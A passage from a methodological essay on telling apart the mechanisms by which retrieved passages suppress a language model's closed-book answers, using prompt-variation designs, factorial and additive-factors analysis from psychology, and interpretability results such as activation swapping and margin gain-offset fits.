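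Even so, progress was slow. In *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search*, Thornton and Gilden judged the results in their field largely inconclusive because the usual methods could not make the necessary distinctions. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) still described serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart". They add that researchers have often confused the order of processing with other properties, such as capacity and the rule for when to stop.

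### Can new prompts separate the mechanisms?

A researcher who cannot inspect a model's internals can still vary the prompt by repeating the false claim, moving the passage or adding a warning about the source. Rival mechanisms may respond differently to these changes, just as serial and parallel search respond differently to extra targets.

This objection is sound, but interpreting the responses requires assuming what psychologists call selective influence, which means that each experimental factor affects only one subprocess. One of Townsend's methods depends on this assumption. The experimenter varies two factors and measures response times for every combination. If each factor adds the same delay whatever the level of the other, the result supports serial processing. If the combined delay is smaller than the sum of the separate delays, it supports parallel processes that must all finish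 before the person responds. Neither conclusion follows if one of the factors slows both subprocesses.

The equivalent assumption for language models is that a prompt change alters one internal quantity, such as the strength of copying, and leaves the others alone. Suppose a researcher adds a warning to the three-city prompt that the passage may contain errors, and the log-odds of Paris against London rise from −2 to +1. At least three explanations fit:

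| Account | Effect of the warning | Logits (Paris, London, third city) | Probability of the third city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halves the boost from copying | 4, 3, 1 | 0.035 |
| B | Removes the boost from copying | 1, 0, 1 | 0.422 |
| B | Halves the boost from copying and restores half of the lost recall | 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.140 |

If the researcher assumes that the warning affects only copying, they can rule out the last explanation. They still can't use the log-odds to distinguish the other two unless they know how much the warning weakens copying. The third city's probability differs in each row, but using it requires assuming that neither the passage nor the warning changes that city's logit.

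Prompt changes in published experiments often break the assumption of selective influence, which is that each change affects only one mechanism. Repeating a false claim gives attention heads more tokens to copy from, but it also lengthens the prompt, and the model may treat the repetition as additional evidence. Telling the model to use its own knowledge may strengthen recall, reduce deference to the passage or discourage abstention. Researchers used masked filler to vary length alone, but it also leaves an unusual gap in the token positions.

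*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* interprets the prior-commitment condition, where the prompt includes the model's own earlier answer, as one where stored knowledge and the document are both active. The earlier answer may make the fact easier to recall, but the model could also be copying that answer or staying consistent with it. The paper places prompts with several conflicting passages in the same category because it holds that they activate stored knowledge implicitly. The experiment did not measure activation separately to support either interpretation.

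A researcher can check some of these assumptions. For example, adding the same warning to the closed-book prompt would show whether the warning alone changes the prior. But the warning might affect recall differently when a passage is present, which is the condition that matters here.

### Mixtures of mechanisms

The accounts so far treat every question alike, but a model might copy on some questions and have weaker recall on others. If account A is true of half the questions and account B of the other half, the third city's average probability is 0.056. A single account in which the passage subtracts 2.3 from Paris and adds 3.7 to London on every question gives the same average but is wrong about every question. Results for individual questions would reveal the two groups in this case, but they would not help if copying and weaker recall both contributed to each answer.

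Research on how models look up facts in a prompt has found such mixtures. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. A model could find the answer in three ways:

- Positional: it notes that Tim is in the fourth clause and takes the item from the fourth clause.
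- Lexical: it uses the name "Tim" to find the item that goes with it.
- Reflexive: it follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which it created earlier.

All three mechanisms give "tea", so answers to ordinary prompts of this kind cannot distinguish them. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They then copied the activations at the last token of that prompt into the run on the first list. The positional mechanism would then give "jam", the lexical mechanism "ale" and the reflexive mechanism "pie".

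In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. A combination of all three predicted the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same method to 22 open models on 29 tasks. Thirteen of the models use rotary position encoding the same way in every layer, and nine vary the encoding between layers. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 22% in Gemma-4 2B, a varied model, to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. It was the largest of the three shares in all thirteen uniform models and in none of the others. But it was only about 37% in Llama-3.1-8B, so even a model's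 most common mechanism may explain less than half of its answers.

Enouen and Galhotra compared three 665-million-parameter models, trained with the same settings, to isolate the effect of position encoding. One used ordinary attention throughout. The other two alternated it with local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, and one of these had no position encoding outside the local layers. The table gives percentages for the versions trained on prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. The three columns on the right show accuracy on three tasks: picking one of four keys that shared no words, picking one of four keys that shared two of their four words, and returning several values for one key.

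| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Unclassified | Picking a key, no shared words | Picking a key, two shared words | Returning several values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, encoding in all layers | 17.6 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 24.1 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 35.0 |
| Some local layers, encoding in all layers | 19.4 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 31.9 | 92.6 | 75.4 | 44.0 |
| Some local layers, encoding only in those | 10.0 | 68.6 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 88.2 | 57.4 | 80.8 |

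The model that used the positional mechanism least was much better at returning several values and much worse at telling similar keys apart. Mechanisms that produce the same answers on an easy prompt can therefore produce different answers on a harder one. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the differences in accuracy to the models' different mixtures of mechanisms. These mixtures cannot be the whole explanation, because the model that used the positional mechanism most was worse at picking keys than the one with ordinary attention.

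These experiments show that "copying" can refer to several mechanisms, and that the mixture varies with the position of the fact, the task and the model's architecture. An explanation that holds for one model on one set of questions may therefore not hold for another. Because the experiments tested lookup in the prompt with no competing prior answer, they do not show how often models mix copying with weaker recall.

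### Why internal access may not settle the matter

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends looking inside models because similar outputs can come from different internal computations. But internal evidence can also fit more than one explanation. The swapping method above can only detect mechanisms the researchers thought of in advance, and it left 20% to 32% of answers unclassified in the small models.

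Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network's internals can meet the usual standards. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 different ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

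They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry it out. They counted a match only if changing a value inside the algorithm affected the output in the same way as making the corresponding change to the neurons. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Passing this demanding causal test therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

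As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Choosing the simplest circuit also failed to identify a single explanation, because more than one circuit tied for simplest.

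These networks are far simpler than language models and are not transformers, so the counts do not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. The attention heads that reverse their effect when the passage changes are a reason to take the problem seriously in transformers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without first finding it. This could show whether a result should transfer between models, but not which mechanism they share.

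Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls what the model does. That standard is enough for an engineer who wants to restore lost prior answers and has found a set of heads whose removal does so. But the restored answers do not establish that the passage weakened recall, because removing heads that copy could restore them even if recall was never weakened.

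Narrower questions can still have definite answers, even if many different circuits could explain the rest of the computation. For example, a researcher can measure how much the components behind the closed-book answer add to the logit of "Paris" with and without the passage, and so tell whether they add less when the passage is present.

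## Tests that vary the retrieved text

Users of most commercial models cannot measure what a component adds to a logit, but they can change the prompt. By comparing prompts that differ in one respect at a time, they can rule out some explanations of why a model stops giving its prior answer. The design below needs only prompts and answers. It is good at testing for effects of length, wording and learned abstention, but poor at separating copying from weaker recall, because both predict the same answers for most changes to a passage.

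### Choosing the questions

A passage can only suppress an answer that the model would otherwise give. *When Context Misleads* (2026) similarly points out that no method of countering a misleading passage can recover a fact that the model can't produce closed-book. The models it tested on ConflictBank, a set of questions with misleading passages, answered only 39.4% to 61.2% correctly without a passage. If a test includes the questions that a model gets wrong closed-book, it will attribute errors to the passage that the model would have made anyway.

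An experimenter could ask each candidate question 20 times closed-book and keep those with at least 18 correct answers. Those runs should not also serve as the baseline. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time has about a 21% chance of passing this filter, and its score will then seem to fall under any new prompt. A fresh set of closed-book runs avoids this problem and shows the noise floor, which is the change due to chance alone.

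Varying how well the model knows the answers also helps. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used nanochat, a family of small models with public training text, and counted the training documents that answer each question. The larger models' closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with 1 to 5. This count measures familiarity without relying on the model's own answers. But even the best nanochat model gave an exactly correct answer to only 25% of the search questions covered by its training text, so few of these questions would pass a strict filter.

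### Seven prompts

The table applies the design to the question about the burning guitar. The instruction and the question stay the same throughout.

| Prompt | Text supplied with the question | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No text | None | Baseline |
| Empty wrapper | The headings that normally surround a passage, with a note that there is none | The wrapper, against no text |
| Neutral filler | Random numbers inside the wrapper | Length, against the empty wrapper |
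| Random passage | A note on the casting of Warren Beatty's first film | Real prose, against filler |
| On-topic passage without the answer | An account of the 1967 festival that names no guitarist | Topic, against the random passage |
| Supporting passage | The same account, with a sentence crediting Hendrix | A stated answer, against the on-topic passage |
| Contradicting passage | The same sentence with Townshend's name | The choice of name, against the supporting passage |

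The point at which the model drops its prior answer narrows the list of causes. If it drops the answer when given only the empty wrapper, neither the length nor the content of a passage is needed to explain the loss. If it keeps the answer with filler but not with a random passage of the same length, length alone is not the cause. If it keeps the answer with a random passage but not with an on-topic one, it has no general rule of abstaining whenever the text lacks the answer. If it drops the answer only with the contradicting passage, the false answer in that passage contributes to the loss, which is consistent with copying, weaker recall, evidence weighing and learned deference.

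Each condition needs several texts, because any single text may be peculiar in some way. The festival account must also contain no other clues to Hendrix. Otherwise, the contradicting version will be incoherent as well as false.

### Matching the prompts

Passages in different conditions should have the same number of tokens, counted with the tested model's own tokeniser, and the same position relative to the question. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, tested six small models on questions about Bangladeshi law. They planned to compare retrieved law with irrelevant legal text of equal length, but their first irrelevant text was only about a quarter as long, so any difference could have come from either relevance or length. They rebuilt it to a median of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the retrieved law, though in 11 of 398 cases the new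 text still shared a section with the retrieved text.

Coding errors can also contaminate a baseline. *In RAG We Trust?* corrects an earlier experiment that was meant to compare prompts with zero to three falsified passages. A rounding rule never returned zero, so the prompts meant to have no falsified passages contained one, and correct answers fell from 115 to 102 out of 147. The new code checks that the two prompts are byte-for-byte identical when it is supposed to change nothing. With that check, the two runs gave 115 and 114 correct answers. The new code also logs every edit, which revealed that a rule for altering numbers in all three passages succeeded in only 6% of cases.

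The wording of the prompt around the retrieved text should be tested separately. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no text and 0% with off-topic passages. But the model was told to use its own knowledge in the first case and to answer only from the text in the second, so the drop combines two changes. Testing each instruction with and without the off-topic passages would separate them. If the prior answers returned when the model was told to use its own knowledge with the passages still in place, the passages alone could not be preventing recall. If they did not return, the instruction to answer only from the text could not be the whole cause.

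Strict wording makes little sense when there is no retrieved text, so Mahadi and colleagues put a short notice where the text would usually go, saying that no context had been provided.

Scoring can create false effects too. Fine-tuning seemed to improve one model by 50.0 percentage points when Mahadi and colleagues accepted only answers in an exact format, but the gain was 3.0 points when they took the highest-scoring option letter instead. A passage that changes how a model phrases its answers could likewise make its performance seem to drop. Answer categories can also overlap. In *In RAG We Trust?*, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood also declined to commit to an answer, so experimenters should record abstention and use of the context answer separately.

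### What each mechanism predicts

The next table gives the simplest prediction of each mechanism acting alone, for questions the model reliably answers closed-book. A † marks cells where the attention and recall accounts predict the same result, so that result cannot distinguish between them.

| Change to the prompt | Attention drawn to the text | Weaker recall | Length, position and filler | Weighing of evidence | Learned deference or abstention |
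|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an empty wrapper | No change † | No change † | No change | No change | More abstentions |
| Put neutral filler in the wrapper | Little change | Varied wrong answers, if any text disturbs recall | Varied wrong answers, more with longer filler | No change | More abstentions, if the model treats filler as a passage |
| Replace the filler with a random passage | Some wrong answers from the passage | More varied wrong answers | No change | No change | More abstentions |
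| Replace the random passage with an on-topic one | More wrong answers from the passage | More varied wrong answers | No change | No change | Abstentions stay high |
| Add the correct answer to the on-topic passage | More prior answers † | More prior answers † | No change | More prior answers | More prior answers, fewer abstentions |
| Add a false answer instead | More context answers † | More context answers, given some copying † | No change | More context answers | More context answers |
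| Keep the false claim but ask about a better-known subject | Fewer context answers † | Fewer context answers † | Fewer lost answers | Fewer context answers | No change |
| Repeat the false claim in place of filler | More context answers † | More context answers † | No change | No change, if the source is the same | No change |
| Add filler around the false passage, or move it | No change † | No change † | Either answer may gain | No change | No change |
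| Permit the model to use its own knowledge | No change † | No change † | No change | No change, unless the wording casts doubt on the text | More prior answers |
| Attribute the false passage to a less reliable source | No change † | No change † | No change | Fewer context answers | No change |

A test can distinguish copying from weaker recall only if the passage contains neither the model's prior answer nor a rival answer. In that case, copying should produce wrong answers that appear in the passage, while weaker recall should produce wrong answers from outside it. Passages that contradict the prior answer, which most published experiments use, are therefore the least useful for distinguishing the two.

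Abstentions complicate even the more useful rows, since a model might answer "unknown" because recall has failed. Researchers can check this by asking each question again as multiple choice, once with "unknown" among the options and once without. If the model chooses the prior answer well above chance when it cannot abstain, a complete failure of recall did not cause those abstentions. If it falls to chance, a learned habit of abstaining is not enough to explain them. The test is limited because recognising "Hendrix" in a list may be easier than producing the name unaided.

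The predictions also assume that each mechanism acts in its simplest form. These explanations can be adjusted afterwards to fit many results, so an experimenter should write down the predictions before collecting answers.

### Close and distant passages

Repantis and colleagues provide the best template for testing topic separately from length. They gave two small models questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, along with 20 snippets of 50 words each. One snippet contained the answer, and the other 19 were distractors. In the hard version, the distractors were the closest matches found by BM25, a sparse retriever. In the other version, the researchers kept four of these and replaced 15 with snippets that BM25 had ranked far lower. They removed any distractor that contained the answer.

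The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Answer snippet alone | With 19 close snippets | With 4 close and 15 distant snippets | Gain from the replacement, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |

The number and length of the snippets stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. For Qwen the interval includes zero, but the share of outputs containing the correct answer anywhere, a looser measure, rose by 9.0 points, with an interval of 2.5 to 15.5.

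The replacement recovered only 21% of Phi-2's loss and 15% of Qwen's. The rest could come from length or the number of snippets. It could also come from the four close snippets that remained, because Gao and colleagues found that the first few hard distractors cause much of the harm. With 80-word snippets, Qwen's gain in exact matches disappeared. This doesn't show that competition is harmless, since longer snippets may make the right one easier to find.

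The answer was always in the prompt, and the models had to answer only from the snippets, so the experiment tested whether they missed evidence in the prompt rather than whether retrieved text suppressed their prior. An experimenter could adapt it to test the prior by removing the answer snippet, permitting the model to use its own knowledge, and asking only questions that it answers reliably closed-book. If the model gave its prior answer more often when the snippets were far from the question's topic than when they were close to it, length could not be the only cause of suppression. If the difference were close to zero with a narrow uncertainty interval, topic could not matter much in that setting, but length and learned abstention would remain possible causes.

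The test should allow for the possibility that distractors improve answers as well as worsen them. *MUDDLE* (2026), which also separates topical from random distractors, notes earlier evidence that some off-topic documents can improve answers. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on the number of distractors and the position of the answer among them.

### Random and matched retrieval

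*Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (Leo, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of retrieval in an otherwise fixed prompt. Four commercial models rewrote patent claims that an examiner had rejected. The prompt contained three earlier amendments, which the researchers chose either at random or to match the legal grounds and the type of claim. If random examples changed the output as much as matched ones, relevance could not be the cause.

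The study's "prior injection" means stock patent phrasing, not facts recalled from the weights. The researchers counted stock phrases per 1,000 characters and predicted that random examples would raise this rate by at least 0.2. They fixed this threshold and the rest of the protocol before making 9,600 calls to the models.

| Model | Stock phrases without examples | Change with random examples | Change with matched examples |
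|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.99 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.40 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.73 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.14 | +0.20 | −0.27 |

The changes were small, differed in direction, and were not statistically significant. Leo and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data are precise enough to confine an effect to a chosen range. It placed the median change within 0.2 of zero for every model. This is a stronger null result than a lack of significance alone, although GPT-4o-mini's −0.27 in the table seems to conflict with it. Individual cases changed by 2 to 8 phrases, so a median near zero does not mean that retrieval left each output unchanged.

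Failed positive controls also weaken the null result. A positive control is a change that should move the measure if the measure works. When the researchers deliberately added stock phrasing to the prompt, the measure moved in the predicted direction only 42% of the time. The null result therefore counts against a large, uniform increase in stock phrasing, but it can't rule out effects that the measure misses.

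A small pilot would have gotten the direction of the effect wrong. With 10 results per condition, random examples appeared to add 0.84 stock phrases to GPT-5.4's output, but with 300 results they appeared to remove 0.12.

A study of whether retrieved text suppresses a model's prior could use a contradicting passage, with a strict instruction to use it, as the positive control. The newer models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed such passages almost every time. If a model still gave its prior answers under that prompt, a null result from a random passage would mean little.

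### Withholding the section that contains the answer

Mahadi and colleagues wrote 150 multiple-choice questions that each depend on one section of law. They tested each question without any legal text, with the relevant section among four others from the same act, and with that section replaced by another from the act. The last condition provides on-topic text that doesn't contain the answer.

An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in all four rotations of the answer order. Random guessing would achieve this 0.39% of the time, and a model that always chose the same letter would never succeed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any fine-tuning.

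| Model | No law | Needed section included | Needed section replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 27.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3 | 76.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0 | 84.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 |

Replacing the needed section lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 15.3 points in the five models that had benefited from the law, so extra legal text on the same subject cannot explain their whole gain. Supplying the law made no clear difference for Llama-3.2-1B under this criterion. That model gained 6.7 points when the options were kept in one fixed order, so its null result is partly due to its answers changing when the options were reordered.

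The comparison between no law and the replaced section is more relevant to lost priors. Compared with no law, text without the needed section lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points, and raised it in four models. Yeh and Li, by contrast, found a near-total loss in the tuned version of Gemma3-27B. One likely reason for the difference is that Mahadi and colleagues scored only the four option letters, so the models could not abstain. However, neighbouring sections of an act may contain useful hints, and the averages include questions that the models could not answer without text. Restricting the comparison to questions that the models reliably answer without text would show whether gains on other questions hide lost priors.

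The length-matched irrelevant text also had modest effects. On 199 bar exam questions, it changed accuracy by −4.6 to +4.0 points compared with no text, depending on the model and language.

### Counterbalancing order and role

When a prompt contains two conflicting passages, the model may favour the first one, the more official one, or simply one of the two answers. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, separated these preferences in Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. One passage might be an official guideline recommending "Agile" and the other a recent team update recommending "Waterfall". Fitch measured e, the log-odds of "Waterfall" against "Agile", in four prompts:

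| Score | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| e₂ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| e₃ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| e₄ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

Each influence comes from a different combination of the four scores:

preference for the word "Waterfall" = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4

effect of being the update = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

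effect of coming second = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

Suppose the scores are 1.7, 2.3, 0.3 and −0.3. The word preference is then 1.0, the effect of being the update is 1.0, and the effect of coming second is −0.3, so the model favours the first passage. An experimenter who only swapped the order would have only the first two scores, e₁ and e₂. These average 2.0, and the experimenter might attribute all of it to the update label. In Fitch's pilot data, a lack of counterbalancing created a false difference of 1.58.

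Fitch tested 13 word pairs in ten versions of the prompt. In the version designed to compare framing with position, the framing effect was 1.054 and the position effect was −0.265, so a preference for the first passage cannot explain the influence of the label. However, the wording of the passages changed along with their labels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the wording. Across all ten versions, the position effect ranged from −0.172 to −0.884 depending on the wording, so a position effect measured with one template is weak evidence of its size in another.

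One comparison tested whether the model favoured the first passage because it was copying a repeated phrase such as "is Agile". If so, removing the phrase should weaken the preference. Removing it strengthened the preference by 0.400 with neutral headings and made no clear difference with official headings. This counts against that particular trigger for copying, but Fitch draws no conclusion about attention heads.

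The same four prompts could help to separate copying from weaker recall. An experimenter would use Hendrix and Townshend as the two answers, each supported by one passage. If copying adds equally to both names and recall is intact, the average of the four scores should equal the closed-book log-odds, because the effects of copying cancel. A lower average would rule out that combination, and could mean weaker recall, a flatter distribution or stronger copying of the false name. An unchanged average would count against weaker recall, unless unequal copying happened to offset it.

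### Changing two things at once

Testing one change at a time can't show whether two changes affect the same process. A factorial design tests every combination, so two changes with two settings each require four prompts. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, explains how to interpret the results. He counts two parts of a process as separate if an experimenter can alter either one without altering the other.

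The simplest evidence that two processes are separate comes from two measures that respond to different factors. Sternberg describes an experiment by Seth Roberts in which rats pressed a lever for food that became available a fixed time after a signal. Lengthening that delay from 20 to 40 seconds made their pressing peak 20 seconds later but hardly changed the peak rate. Giving food on 80% of trials instead of 20% raised the peak rate by 42 presses a minute but shifted the time of the peak by only about one second. The rats' timing and how fast they press appear to depend on separate processes.

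For a language model, the two measures could be the abstention rate and the share of context answers among the replies that answer. Suppose a stricter instruction changed only the abstention rate, and repeating the false claim changed only the share of context answers. A single process affected by both factors could not easily explain that pattern. Both effects and both absences of effect are necessary, because a measure that doesn't respond to one factor may not respond to anything.

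#### Additive factors

Often there is only one measure, such as the share of prior answers, and several processes contribute to it. Sternberg's additive-factors method deals with this case. For reaction times, it uses the same rule as Townsend's test for serial processing: if each factor slows a different stage, the delays add up. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* gives the usual test, which in terms of two changes to a prompt is:

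interaction = M(both changes) − M(first only) − M(second only) + M(neither)

M is the average result, and the interaction is zero when the effects add.

Accuracy may follow a different rule. *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing* describes a model in which the probability of a correct response is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at two steps. Suppose a language model must first recall Hendrix and then decide to state the name. Long filler lowers the probability of recall from 0.9 to 0.6, and a strict instruction lowers the probability of stating the name from 0.8 to 0.4. The accuracies are:

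| Filler | Permissive instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Long | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The interaction is 0.12 in accuracy and 0.45 in log-odds, but zero in the logarithm of accuracy, because logarithms turn products into sums. The researcher therefore has to choose the scale based on the hypothesis, before looking at the results. Sternberg adds that the product rule holds for averages only if the two contributions are uncorrelated. It would fail if the facts that were hardest to recall were also those the model was least likely to state once it had recalled them.

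Recall raises the logit of the prior answer and copying raises the logit of the context answer. If repeating the false claim affects only copying, and the subject's fame affects only recall, the two effects should therefore add in the log-odds between the answers. Evidence weighing predicts the same result if repetition makes the passage seem more reliable, because Bayes' rule also adds the prior and the evidence in log-odds. But additive effects would count against the hypothesis that the passage removes the same proportion of recall for every subject. If one mention of the false answer halved recall's contribution and three mentions quartered it, a famous subject's advantage of 2 logits would shrink to 1 and then to 0.5, so fame and repetition would interact.

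#### Assumptions

Sternberg requires factors to change how a process runs without adding, removing or replacing any process. Adding a passage to a closed-book prompt breaks this rule because it introduces a new process, copying from the passage. All the prompts in a factorial experiment should therefore contain a passage, with the closed-book runs kept as a separate baseline.

Sternberg (2013) explains in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that additive effects support the joint hypothesis that the processes run in successive stages and that each factor affects only one of them. They do not prove it, because other models can produce the same pattern. *Reading Aloud* describes one, the cascade, in which each process passes on partial results before it has finished. Sternberg replies that every such model so far also relies on distinct processes and on each factor affecting only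 one of them. That weaker conclusion is enough here, because copying and recall can change separately without one finishing before the other starts. An interaction is harder to interpret, because the processes may be distinct even though the chosen factors affect both.

A finding of no interaction also requires precise data. With accuracies near 50% and 400 independent answers per prompt, the standard error of the interaction is 5 percentage points, so a study could easily miss an interaction of 8 points. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence about other questions, so *In RAG We Trust?* based its intervals on 37 distinct questions, not on its 1,911 generated answers.

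Researchers should also analyse each model separately, because an average can hide differences between models as easily as differences between questions. *Small is beautiful* demonstrates this problem by simulating an additive-factors experiment in which people perform the task in different ways.

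## Tests that use answer probabilities and model versions

Answer probabilities show even shifts too small to change the model's answer. Comparing base and tuned versions of a model can show whether tuning produced these shifts. These data rule out more explanations than answers alone, but several mechanisms still predict the same results.

### Generic and semantic parts

In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty and colleagues split the effect of a relevant document on an answer's log-probability into two parts:

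generic part G = (with irrelevant text) − (with no text)

semantic part S = (with relevant text) − (with irrelevant text)

G and S add up to the whole shift, whether it is measured in log-probabilities or log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of Hendrix are 2.2 closed-book, 1.4 with the note on Warren Beatty's film and 0.2 with a festival account that names no guitarist. G is then 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8 and S is 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.2, so the topic lowered the log-odds more than the mere presence of a passage did.

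Satvaty and colleagues studied memorised text rather than answers to questions. They gave three instruction-tuned models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of web pages and scored the next 32 tokens. The relevant and irrelevant texts were the nearest and farthest matches among 67,655 documents. The table gives the average parts for continuations with a log-probability above −16 in at least one condition.

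| Model | G, 32 tokens | G, 64 tokens | G, 128 tokens | S, 32 tokens | S, 64 tokens | S, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.05 | −3.35 | −1.11 | −0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.42 | −0.32 | 0.14 | −2.05 | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| Falcon-7B | −0.94 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −1.70 | −0.23 | −0.16 |

The sign of the generic part differed between models, and in two of them it also changed with the length of the opening. The average semantic part was always negative, though partly because of a few large falls. For OLMo with the two longer openings, slightly more than half of the continuations became more likely when relevant text replaced irrelevant text. Adding an instruction to the prompt left the average semantic part negative in only six of the nine cases.

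If the two texts are equally long, a negative S is evidence that length is not the only cause. It is consistent with both the copying of related words and similar content disrupting recall. A large negative G with an S near or above zero suggests a learned response to off-topic text. The tuned Gemma3-27B fits this pattern, since it lost more answers with random passages than with distracting ones. G combines several effects, which an experimenter can separate further by adding the empty wrapper and the neutral filler as intermediate steps.

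### Gain and offset

An average shift hides whether strong and weak priors move by the same amount. To find out, an experimenter can take the margin, meaning the log-odds between two chosen answers, for many questions and fit a straight line:

new margin = a × old margin + b

Here a is the gain and b is the offset. Suppose four questions have margins of 4, 2, 0 and −2 in favour of the prior answer, and a passage changes them to 1, 0, −1 and −2. The new margin falls by 1 each time the old margin falls by 2, so a = 0.5. An old margin of 0 becomes −1, so b = −1. The model now keeps its prior answer only if the old margin was above −b/a = 2.

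A positive gain alone never changes which of two answers is more likely, because it doesn't change the sign of the margin between them. Accuracy on two-way choices therefore can't detect such a gain. For each of several mechanisms, the table gives the simplest prediction for the margin between the prior answer and the context answer.

| What the passage does | Gain | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Copying adds a fixed amount to the context answer | 1 | Negative |
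| The model applies Bayes' rule to equally reliable passages | 1 | Negative |
| Recall loses the same amount on every question | 1 | Negative |
| Recall loses the same proportion on every question | Below 1 | Near 0 |
| The model discounts its prior, then adds the evidence | Below 1 | Negative |
| All probabilities flatten | Below 1 | 0 |

An offset therefore suggests a push towards one answer, and a lower gain suggests that the passage weakens existing preferences, but neither identifies the cause. Random error in the old margins also lowers the fitted gain. If the error's variance is a quarter of the true variance between questions, a true gain of 1 is estimated as 0.8.

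#### Irrelevant text in multimodal models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, fitted this line to models that take images and text. They asked yes-or-no questions about pictures and added a random Wikipedia sentence to the prompt. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B on four question sets, the gain was 0.48 to 0.62, the offset was −0.92 to −1.61 (toward "no"), and the line explained 74% to 90% of the variance. The fit was poorer elsewhere, with the line explaining 42% of the variance for Qwen2-VL-7B on one set.

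They offer two explanations for the line. One is dilution. If the original tokens keep a share λ of the attention, and the added text alone would give a margin m_C, the new margin is roughly:

λ × old margin + (1 − λ) × m_C

The gain is then λ and the offset is (1 − λ) × m_C. In the other, Bayesian explanation, the model wrongly treats the text as evidence about the picture. Both explanations fit the same values of a and b.

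The control prompts are more informative. The table shows LLaVA's results on questions about whether an object is in the picture. One introductory line was neutral, and the other described the text after it as possibly related to the image.

| Text added to the prompt | Gain | Offset | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral line alone | 0.819 | −0.455 | 6.7 |
| Neutral line and sentence | 0.706 | −1.243 | 14.5 |
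| "Possibly related" line alone | 0.583 | −0.910 | 13.5 |
| "Possibly related" line and sentence | 0.554 | −1.046 | 16.5 |
| The same line and sentence, before the question | 0.726 | −0.041 | 3.7 |

With the "possibly related" wording, the introductory line produced most of the gain even with no irrelevant sentence after it. Longer sentences did not reduce the gain either (0.70 for short ones and 0.74 for long ones, placed before the question), although dilution should reduce it. Even the long sentences were short, so this is weak evidence about long passages. The rates of changed answers are uncertain, because the rate listed here as 16.5% is 2.3% in the paper's main results.

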